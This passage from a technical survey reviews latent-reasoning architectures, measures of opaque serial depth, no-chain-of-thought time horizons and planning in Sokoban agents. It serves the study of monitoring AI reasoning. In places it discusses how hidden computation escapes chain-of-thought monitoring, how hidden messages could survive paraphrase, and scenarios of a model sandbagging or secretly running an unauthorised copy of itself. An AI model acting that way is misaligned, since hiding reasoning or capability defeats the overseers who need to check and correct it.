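Most of the later work suggests that pretrained models do not search this way. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (*The Illusion of Superposition?*, 2026) fine-tuned four models on ProsQA by Coconut's method, then removed the thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Accuracy fell by one percentage point at most. When they decoded the thoughts into words, the final answer dominated from the first step, whereas in a model with written reasoning the correct intermediate category dominated until the answer took over at the end. The fine-tuned Coconut model apparently finds the answer while it reads the question and copies it from thought to thought.

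Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained each model to answer directly, with written steps or with latent thoughts, so that all three ways of answering had the same training. On both sets of logic puzzles, Coconut scored the same with latent thoughts as without them.

Hao and colleagues found that ProsQA accuracy rose as they raised the number of thoughts from zero to six. But each additional thought also replaced a written step, and the model often made mistakes in written steps, such as inventing links. The improvement may therefore have come from writing fewer steps.

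Small networks that learn the puzzle from scratch do seem to search. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a two-layer network whose score fell from 94.5 percent to 13.8 percent without its thoughts, and those thoughts gave weight to wrong neighbours as well as to the right next step. Width mattered more than depth, as the theory suggests. At about 15 million parameters, a wide two-layer network scored 96 percent, compared with 72 percent for a narrow twelve-layer one.

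Pretraining on text appears to make a model less able to hold several options at once, because it trains the model to settle on one next word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of several words into Pythia-1B, an open language model, at successive points in its pretraining. The longer the model had trained, the more its last layers narrowed the mixture down.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* In the models they studied, a single latent thought could encode several candidates, but the models dropped some of them before exploring them properly. When the researchers swamped the last thought with random noise, Coconut on Llama still solved about 20 percent of the arithmetic problems, compared with 34 percent without the noise. Similar noise in a written chain reduced accuracy to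 almost nothing. Models trained to match each thought to a written step rely more on their thoughts, but those thoughts hold fewer alternatives.

Decoded patterns are weak evidence of a search. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses the pause-token version of Coconut as a control because it keeps the thought positions and training stages but doesn't feed a hidden state back into the model. If the same pattern appears in the control, the pattern is not evidence that feeding the hidden state back is responsible.

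In arithmetic, by contrast, the models do use at least some of their thoughts, and those thoughts are often legible. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's problems, someone does three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find the total time. The most likely words decoded from the successive hidden vectors included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. For problems that the models got right, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover a complete correct solution in up to 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model. They had less success with wrong answers, which an overseer would most want explained.

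Stronger results on mathematics have so far come with much longer outputs. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports 79.3 percent on MATH-500 for a model trained with reinforcement learning to switch in and out of latent reasoning, compared with 46.6 percent for Coconut. But that model used about 1,700 tokens per problem and Coconut used about ten, so the comparison doesn't isolate what hidden states contribute.

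### Blended words and invented words

*Soft Thinking* (2025) presents a method that needs no training. Instead of sampling a word, it feeds back an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

next input = sum over all words *k* of probability(*k*) × embedding(*k*)

If the model assigns 60 percent probability to "add" and 40 percent to "multiply", the next input is a 60–40 blend of the two. The paper describes this as implicitly exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel, and reports higher accuracy with shorter outputs.

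*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that the basic method scored lower than ordinary sampling. Across eight benchmarks, the average scores of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models fell from 78.5 to 72.1, from 82.4 to 80.1 and from 83.0 to 79.2.

They then compared one model's predictions at nearly a million reasoning steps after the blend and after each of the top two words alone. The prediction after the blend was almost the same as the one after the top word, and usually very different from the one after the second word. When they forced a 60–40 blend, traces of both words appeared in the first two or three layers, and then the second word faded. Soft thinking thus behaves much like ordinary reasoning that always picks the most likely word. Adding random noise to the blend's weights stopped the model from simply following the top word and raised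 accuracy above that of written reasoning.

The blends also put nearly all their weight on one word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the uncertainty in the blend weights for QwQ-32B, one of the same models, and found an average of 0.18 nats, roughly that of a 96–4 split between two words. A blend could in theory carry far more information than a single word, but models that never trained on blends make little use of this capacity, so Premise 2 stays close to true for them until they are trained to use it.

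Abstract chain of thought still feeds only one discrete token at a time back into the model, but the tokens are not words. In *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), a model reasons in a reserved set of new tokens that have no meaning to begin with. In the paper's illustration, thirteen of these tokens, with labels such as C, AE and BB, replace an eight-step solution to a problem about a car journey.

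A warm-up teaches the model to use the new tokens. The model first trains on sequences containing a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. A mask lets the abstract tokens, but not the answer, attend to the written solution, so information from the solution can reach the answer only through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. Next, the model generates abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them without the written solution. After several rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning favours strings of abstract tokens that lead to answers another language model judges to be good.

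Ramji and colleagues report performance comparable to that of written reasoning in mathematics, instruction following and questions that need several facts, with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. A few abstract tokens became very common and most stayed rare, a distribution much like that of words in a natural language.

Premise 2 holds here, since only sampled tokens return to the first layer. But the claim in premise 4 that people can read the computation that runs across tokens is false here. An observer can record every abstract token without knowing what any of them means, and nothing in the reinforcement learning stage makes them correspond to the steps of a human solution.

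### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer writes ordinary words and returns the hidden vector alongside them. If *h* is the final hidden vector at the previous token and *e* is the embedding of the word just sampled, then

next input = (*W*ₕ × *h*) ⊙ σ(*W*ₑ × *e*)

where the two *W*s are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ gives numbers between 0 and 1, so the word acts as a row of dials that turn each entry of the transformed hidden vector up or down. The extra work when the model runs is two matrix multiplications per token, less than 1 percent of a pass.

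Training is harder than for an ordinary transformer, which can train on a whole text at once because every input is a known word. Here, each input depends on the hidden vector from the token before, so exact training would have to go through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues approximate it with a few parallel passes. They run an ordinary first pass, then shift all the final hidden vectors one place to the right, combine them with the words and run the whole text again. A third pass does the same with the vectors from the second.

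They used single passes for the first 75 percent of training, then introduced the extra passes. When trained with only one and two passes, the model became unstable if the feedback ran for longer than in training. Using three passes in just 3 percent of the batches fixed this, and the loss then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback. They don't know why three passes are enough.

The models had a billion parameters. The table compares one trained on 400 billion tokens, using 28 percent more compute than usual, with ordinary transformers of the same size after instruction tuning. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and the other two test programming.

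| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| MBPP | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent once the model reads the prompt twice. Before instruction tuning, feedback also tended to shorten the written reasoning, as we would expect if some of the reasoning were happening in the hidden vectors. The effect weakened after tuning, perhaps because the example solutions came from ordinary word-by-word reasoning.

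The design allows a hidden calculation to run through a whole text, but there is indirect evidence that this model's calculations are short. Wang and colleagues took four finished solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and reconstructed the model's KV cache from the words with three parallel passes. In three passes, a result can return to the first layer only twice. Even so, the reconstruction agreed with the original run on the most likely next token at 99.88 percent of positions. It should have lost any long calculation that existed only in the hidden vectors. Training never used more than three passes either, so it did little to encourage longer calculations, though training with more passes could change that.

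Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design makes written reasoning harder to monitor, and suggest tools that read the hidden states directly. Reading the ordinary text is not enough, because the hidden vector can carry information that bypasses it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* therefore treats scaled-up versions of the design as especially concerning. It also does not count Coconut's thoughts, blended words or abstract tokens as readable steps.

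Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, compare their design with nine earlier ones that pass deep states to later tokens, seven of them from 2026. In two models, they found that feeding back a block slightly below the top gave a lower loss than feeding back the final layers, possibly because the top specialises in choosing the next word, which the model receives as its next input anyway. Their design lets every part of every layer use the previous token's outputs from the same depth and above. On a model with 4 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy over 17 benchmarks from 45.1 to 47.0 percent, and it had a lower loss than the full-bandwidth transformer at all three sizes tested.

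### When loops share a cache

A looped transformer can also carry hidden results from token to token without a feedback vector, if its loops share slots in the KV cache. Normally each loop has its own slot, so loop 1 on a new token reads only what loop 1 stored for earlier tokens. Geiping and colleagues describe a version of Huginn that saves memory by using fewer slots than loops, so later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. With ten loops and five slots, for example, the last five loops overwrite what the first five stored, and loop 1 on a new token reads what a later loop stored for earlier tokens.

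| Slot | Loops that write to it | What remains when the token is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, then 6 | Loop 6 |
| 2 | 2, then 7 | Loop 7 |
| 3 | 3, then 8 | Loop 8 |
| 4 | 4, then 9 | Loop 9 |
| 5 | 5, then 10 | Loop 10 |

When the model starts on the second token, B, slot 1 for the first token, A, holds the keys and values from loop 6. Loop 1 on B reads that slot, so it can build on five completed loops of work from A. By loop 6 on B, that work is ten loops deep, and the model stores the result in slot 1 for B. Loop 1 on the third token, C, reads it and continues from there. After ten loops on each token, the chain is 10 loops long for A, 15 for B and 20 for C. Each further token adds five, so the chain reaches 5,005 loops by the thousandth token, although the model never runs more than ten loops on any one token.

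The number of cache slots determines how fast the chain of hidden computation grows. With ten slots it doesn't grow, because each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. With a single slot, loop 1 reads what loop 10 stored for the previous token, so each token adds nine loops to the chain. If a developer promises that a model runs at most ten loops per token, we therefore can't put a limit on the hidden computation over a whole answer unless the developer also discloses how the cache works. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing slots between loops makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

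The model still has to output tokens in between, since each one provides five more loops, but they could be any words, even ones unrelated to the calculation. The finding by He and colleagues that filler adds no serial depth holds for ordinary transformers but would not hold here.

A model may not use the longer chain even when it is available. In ordinary training, and normally when reading a prompt, all tokens go through loop 1 together, then loop 2, and so on, so loop 1 on B can use only the results of loop 1 on A. The longer chain becomes available when the model generates tokens one after another, but ordinary training does not directly prepare the model to use it. Developers could train for this deliberately, for instance with repeated parallel passes like those of the full-bandwidth transformer.

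### What has held these designs back

The main obstacle to carrying hidden states between tokens is that training can no longer run in parallel across them. Coconut needs *n* + 1 sequential passes to train on *n* thoughts, which is tolerable for six thoughts but not for thousands. The Feedback Transformer of 2020, which let every layer use a summary of all layers at earlier tokens, had to process its training texts one token at a time. Memory for backpropagation is also a problem, as it is in looped models, and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad describe models that reason in hidden states as still fragile and hard to optimise.

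Learning to use the hidden channel is a separate difficulty. Without its staged training, Coconut did worse on arithmetic than a model that answered immediately, so it needed written solutions during training to learn to reason in hidden states.

Parallel passes have removed much of the overhead in pretraining, but reinforcement learning remains awkward. Developers often generate answers with one version of a model and then use them to update another. The update requires the probability that the second version assigns to each token. An ordinary transformer computes all these probabilities in one pass, but a full-bandwidth transformer has to replay the answer token by token to recover its own hidden vectors, or approximate them. Wang and colleagues propose ways around this but have not tested them in training. The current design also can't predict several tokens at once, which is a common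 way to speed up generation.

The economic case for full-bandwidth models is also modest. The larger ones use 28 to 50 percent more training compute and roughly match ordinary models trained on 1.5 times as many tokens. A developer with plenty of text could get much the same result by training an ordinary transformer for longer, so the reason to switch is stronger for a developer that is running out of good text.

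## Measuring computation that leaves no readable trace

Loops, shared cache slots and returned hidden vectors all let a model compute for longer before it produces something people can read. They are hard to compare because one developer counts loops and another counts thoughts. Even a layer isn't a fixed unit, since it's unclear whether a normalisation step counts as one. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a common measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that a system can carry out without passing through something readable.

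### The definition

The measure treats a network as a circuit in which each wire carries one number. A gate can combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. It can also apply a function to one number if each piece of the function is analytic, meaning that a power series can approximate it. The exponential in a softmax meets this condition, as does the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. All numbers have the same fixed precision, and each gate counts as one step.

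Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the shallowest:

depth(*f*) = minimum, over all allowed circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

A circuit is allowed if its number of gates is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count, which excludes giant lookup tables. The depth is the minimum over all allowed circuits, so it depends on what the network computes and not on how programmers wrote it.

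We then choose which points in the computation count as readable, always including the system's input and output. For each readable point, we find the minimum depth of a circuit that computes it from the readable points before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths. If every sampled token counts as readable, the count restarts at each token, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass, though its whole computation is about a thousand times deeper.

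The small network mentioned earlier has two hidden layers of four units. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four values by weights in one step, adds the products in two and applies a ReLU in one. The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

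### From nine steps to eleven thousand

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and wrote a program to do it automatically. The table gives both results at each model's maximum text length, treating tokens as the only readable points.

| Model | Depth by hand | Depth by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
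| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. The smallest model's depth is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens, so a full context of 32,768 tokens accounts for 120 of the 4,490 steps.

The program gives figures about 28 percent higher than a careful count by hand because it misses shortcuts. Suppose a network multiplies six inputs by six weights, adds the products and then adds a constant. The multiplications take one step, adding the products in pairs takes three, and adding the constant takes one more. But three rounds of adding in pairs are also enough for seven numbers, so a careful person includes the constant in the sum and saves a step. The program takes a few seconds, while checking a new architecture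 by hand can take several hours.

Developers can use the program before training a model because it needs only the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feedforward networks. The model had 11 billion active parameters and a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such designs probably have less depth than dense ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the experts, since the two designs differ in other ways, including text length.

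### How depth grows in other designs

How depth grows as developers scale up a design matters more than hand calculations for particular models. *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width of the hidden vectors, *T* the number of tokens, and *T*_cot the number of those tokens in the chain of thought.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in words | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
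| Network with recurrent layers | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Continuous latent reasoning | *L* × *T*_cot × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a network with recurrent layers, each layer passes a state to the same layer at the next token. A hidden path of computation can go up a layer or across to the next token, but never back down. With 48 layers and 10,000 tokens, the longest path has about 10,048 steps. Continuous latent reasoning lets the path return to the first layer at each token, so 10,000 hidden thoughts give a path of 480,000 layer steps.

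An unreadable memory removes the limit on depth because a model can read an entry, process it further and write it back during each query. A stored item may therefore contain the results of any number of earlier passes. We could still bound depth by the total number of queries, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that bound would probably be too high to be reassuring.

Some designs that look deep turn out to be fairly shallow, because the definition takes the shallowest circuit. Mamba, an alternative to attention, updates a hidden state at every token, which looks like a chain as long as the text. A simplified version of the update is

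*s*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *s*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

where *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ don't depend on the previous state. Substituting one update into the next gives

*s*ₜ = (*a*ₜ × *a*ₜ₋₁) × *s*ₜ₋₂ + (*a*ₜ × *b*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ)

which has the same form. Two updates therefore combine into one, as two instructions did in the cup problem, and a tree can combine 10,000 of them in 14 rounds. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Mamba models are only moderately deeper than comparable transformers for this reason, even when they run one token at a time in practice.

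### Deciding what is readable before training

The measurement depends on which points in the computation count as readable. One test that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest is whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point alone. But the test requires a trained model, so a developer can run it only after paying for the training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a version in September 2026 that avoids this problem, and later turned it into a paper. It counts a point as readable if it is "natural-language-rooted", which requires three things:

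- Pretraining taught the model to produce material people can understand at that point, such as text, code or images.
- Practically every token the model can output there got its meaning from that pretraining. Tokens with a set meaning, such as an end-of-text marker, are also allowed.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

Coconut's vectors, blended words and abstract tokens all fail the second condition. The third condition is needed because a developer could train one network to turn hidden vectors into paragraphs and another to turn the paragraphs back into vectors, then put the pair between two passes of a model. Words would appear at every step, but they might be only a code for the vectors.

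The Redwood researchers also rule out training that sends gradients back through the tokens. In ordinary training, gradients stop at the sampled token. If they could pass through it, training would shape the tokens, like the model's hidden activations, to suit the layers that process them next, and people might not be able to understand the result.

An outsider can check all of this from the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model. Ordinary prompting, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and reinforcement learning don't change the result. This makes the measure useful for deciding whether to build a model at all, but it leaves out much of what training does to the text.

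### A worked case

Redwood's measure, called NLS depth, uses more powerful gates. Each gate can compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, this gives roughly

depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where *L* is again the number of layers, *d* is the width of the hidden vectors, *S* is the length of the text and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The formula assumes that every layer attends to the whole text, that attention heads use vectors of about 128 numbers, and that the feedforward network is four times as wide as the hidden vectors.

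In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, most of the steps in a layer come from six sums that have to be done one after another.

| Operation in one layer | Numbers to add | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Making queries, keys and values | 8,192 | 13 |
| Comparing a query with a key | 128 | 7 |
| Adding up the values from all tokens | 131,072 | 17 |
| Combining the attention heads | 8,192 | 13 |
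| First feedforward matrix | 8,192 | 13 |
| Second feedforward matrix | 32,768 | 15 |
| Everything else | | 8 |
| Total | | 86 |

Sixty layers of 86 steps each give a depth of 5,160 steps. Making the model write its reasoning in words doesn't change this figure, but loops and latent reasoning multiply it.

| How the model runs | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| One pass per token, with any amount of written reasoning | 5,160 |
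| The whole pass looped twice | 10,320 |
| The whole pass looped four times | 20,640 |
| 1,000 latent steps in a row | 5,160,000 |

According to the Redwood researchers, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. With two loops, this model stays well within the ordinary range, and with four it is slightly above it. With a thousand latent steps, its depth is about 300 times the top of that range. The measure therefore separates long latent reasoning from everything else well, but it doesn't sharply distinguish a looped model from a deep ordinary one.

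Even a twofold increase in depth, which a model gets by running the same layers twice, is large by historical standards. Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Under a standard scaling law, parameters should grow as the square root of training compute, so depth should grow as the eighth root of compute. If compute continues to grow fivefold each year, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, per year and doubles every three to four years.

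These figures are not comparable with DeepMind's, so comparing Gemma 3 27B's 11,662 with the ceiling of 17,000 would be a mistake. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 by DeepMind's count and 1,954 by Redwood's, because a Redwood gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply a ReLU in a single step. The small network with a depth of nine would have a depth of one under Redwood's definition, because it turns one number into one number and a single Redwood gate could replace it at 32-bit precision.

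### Where the number misleads

All these figures are upper bounds, because nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. Researchers instead describe one circuit and count its steps. A low bound limits what a model can compute unseen, but a high bound may mean only that nobody has found a shallower circuit, or that the model could do long calculations but doesn't. The bound also depends on how hard someone has worked to lower it, so the Redwood researchers recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, after working equally hard to lower both bounds.

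DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, shows how operations that take little compute can inflate the score. Each of its 61 layers twice runs a routine called Sinkhorn–Knopp, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. But the routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning that the model learned. Without it, the longest path is 25 percent shorter. The Redwood researchers call this a flaw in their definition. They are less sure about Kimi-K3, whose recurrent variant of attention makes it deeper than a normal transformer of its size. They consider its extra depth somewhat worrying, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

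Deciding what counts as readable can change the result far more than any counting error. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded correct intermediate sums from Coconut's thoughts on arithmetic problems. If we counted those thoughts as readable, a Coconut-style version of the worked example would have a depth of about 5,160 instead of 5.16 million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume for their calculation that such thoughts are unreadable, but leave open whether they are.

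Redwood's rule errs in the other direction if reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's reasoning into strings that no one can follow. The rule still counts every token as readable, so the measured depth stays the same. The Redwood researchers accepted this deliberately, because a rule that required legible text would depend on how training turned out. It would also give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less honest.

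They also considered requiring that a model perform just as well after another system rewrites its reasoning in different words. Rewriting would destroy most messages hidden in the choice of words, so a model that relied on them would do worse. But developers can't know before training whether a model will pass, and it's unclear how well current models would do. A model could also encode its hidden vectors in the meaning of unrelated sentences, and that meaning would survive the rewriting.

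Intermediate output can be readable without explaining the model's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly. If every draft counts as readable, the model's opaque serial depth is only the depth of one revision. But the drafts may not show why the model made its changes, whereas a chain of thought often sets out the reasoning.

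Depth also doesn't measure how much computation happens in parallel. Suppose a thousand agents, each already reasoning in hidden states, stop writing messages to one another and start exchanging hidden vectors. Over the same running time, the longest chain would hardly change, but the amount of computation that humans can't see would grow about a thousandfold. The Redwood researchers propose tracking that total separately.

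### How much models can do without writing

A more direct test is to give models problems and forbid them to write any working. Gould, Ward and colleagues developed a set of these tests in *Think Fast*, published in June 2026. The follow-up post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes their method and applies it to Astra, which OpenAI released in September.

The tests cover 37 benchmarks, including mathematics, puzzles, programming and spotting sabotage. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token. The researchers estimate how long each problem takes a person, then fit a curve to the model's results, after correcting for lucky guesses:

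success rate = σ(*a* × ln(*t* / *h*))

Here *t* is the human time, σ is the same squashing function as in the halting rules, and *a* is a negative number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50 percent, so *h* is the model's time horizon. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, *h* was 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

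The method barely worked for Astra, which scored at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks. Because Astra failed so few long tasks, the fitted horizon was 2.5 hours and the interval had no useful upper end. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra had scored close to the maximum, they got 9.2 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

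That guess depends heavily on invented failures. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks lasting two to four hours, and that its success rate doesn't follow the assumed curve. On that view, the data support little more than "somewhere north of 8 minutes". But even the low estimates are well above GPT-5.5's three minutes, and the models' individual scores don't depend on the curve. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra solved 77 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, it solved 55 percent, compared with 1 percent for GPT-5.5. The improvement on Sudoku was small, from 25 to 31 percent.

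The increase also came sooner than the researchers had expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites their median forecast from *Think Fast*, which was that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The UK AI Security Institute separately estimated a 30-minute horizon for Astra, using only mathematics tasks.

A time horizon is closer than depth to what an overseer wants to know, but it also has weaknesses. A model may score below its ability because nobody has found the right prompt or because it is deliberately underperforming. Fine-tuning it on similar problems might bring out its full ability, but it might also teach the model something new. Overseers also can't measure a time horizon before the model exists.

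### Human minutes, hidden steps and layers

Human time is also a poor guide to the number of serial steps. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) uses questions that can only be answered by linking several facts. One set goes from a city to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, then to the element with that atomic number. Making the city harder to identify adds links. The table gives the percentage of one-word answers that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, got right.

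| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100 | 30 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that someone who knew the facts could answer any of these in under two minutes. Astra often fails on the longest version, though it solves some mathematics problems that take people half an hour. Those problems may need fewer sequential steps than the time people spend on them suggests, since a network can try several approaches in parallel or recognise a familiar pattern. The study is informal, with 24 prompts and 20 to 50 attempts at each. Still, Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

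Plotting hidden ability against depth for many models would help check both measures. Outsiders can't do this for the strongest models because their developers keep the architectures secret. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, hidden ability changed a lot between the two models while depth changed only modestly, so depth can't fully explain the difference.

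Subramani suspects that looping helps more than its depth would suggest. Suppose an ordinary model stores the name of an airport's inventor in the weights of layer 10, but doesn't identify the city the question refers to until layer 40. It can't go back to layer 10 to look up the name. A looped model can look it up on its next pass, even if the two models have the same total depth. This is a hypothesis about Astra, whose design OpenAI has not published in detail, but it points to a real gap in the measure, because two circuits with equally long paths can differ in how easily training can use them.

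Adding filler text to prompts also suggests that performance depends on more than depth. Astra scored 12 percentage points higher on competition mathematics problems when each was followed by the numbers from 1 to 500, in a test by the researchers who made the time-horizon estimate. In an ordinary transformer, filler adds parallel computation but almost no depth.

### What a depth limit rules out

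Opaque serial depth quantifies premise 1 of the fixed-compute argument. It also accounts for premise 2, because it counts hidden chains of computation that run across tokens. An ordinary transformer, or one with a fixed number of loops, still has an upper limit on how many steps an internal search can run without passing through a token. A model with open-ended latent reasoning has no such limit unless the developer caps the latent steps.

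The limit applies to the length of a computation, regardless of its purpose. A high depth is therefore not evidence of an inner optimizer. DeepSeek's rescaling routine, for example, adds thousands of steps but can't contain a learned objective, because it has no learned parameters. A low depth also doesn't rule out a short search that serves a goal of the model's own, since Leela's chess network looks several moves ahead in 15 layers.

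To rule out a dangerous search, we would also need to know how many steps it takes. The Redwood researchers expect that plans such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company would require a lot of serial thought, because they involve developing and revising a strategy. They describe this partly as a hope, and accept that a model could do some harm without much hidden reasoning. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes at most three linked steps. By the same rough count, Astra can already manage four or five.

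## What recurrent models do with extra steps: refinement, search or planning

Opaque serial depth measures how long a hidden computation could run, but a network with thousands of steps available might use them all to refine one guess. Whether recurrence makes inner optimizers more likely depends on what networks learn to do with the steps.

A network finding its way through a maze could use refinement, search or goal-directed choice. In refinement, it corrects a single route a little at each step. In search, it holds several possible routes and drops the worse ones. In goal-directed choice, it also represents what makes a route good, such as reaching the exit, and selects moves by that standard even in mazes unlike those it trained on. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an inner optimizer requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective, so refinement alone does not meet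 it.

| Grade | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Refinement | Later steps improve the answer, and harder cases use more of them |
| Search | Hidden states encode several candidates, and editing those states changes the output to match |
| Goal-directed choice | The same objective selects actions in settings unlike the training ones |

Taking more steps on harder cases is not evidence of search, since a thermostat also runs the heating for longer in a colder house. Finding candidate solutions in the hidden states isn't enough either, because the network may never use them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to edit those states and see whether the output changes.

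### Sokoban agents that plan

The clearest case of learned planning in a recurrent network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network called DRC on the game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The main version runs three layers three times before each move and carries its hidden state over to the next move. It has no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. It still solved more levels when Guez and colleagues gave it extra computation by showing it the opening position repeatedly before its first move.

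In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy with 1.29 million parameters. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and more than sixteen lowered it slightly. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, it tended to put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it ran without them.

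*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) tested whether such an agent has a plan by training probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had apparently already computed much of the answer.

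The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In one level, the agent began with an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 more runs through its layers, the decoded routes predicted its later behavior more accurately.

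They then edited the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They used the directions the probes had learned to change the activations, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with an arrow. The table shows how often the agent took the long route to solve the level after these edits and after edits in random directions.

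| Layer edited | Agent's own path | Random edit | Path of a box | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise edit on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90 percent of box movements up to 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they required success in only one of the alternative directions that did not obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's own path worked only 7 percent of the time. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

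### Walking in circles to gain time

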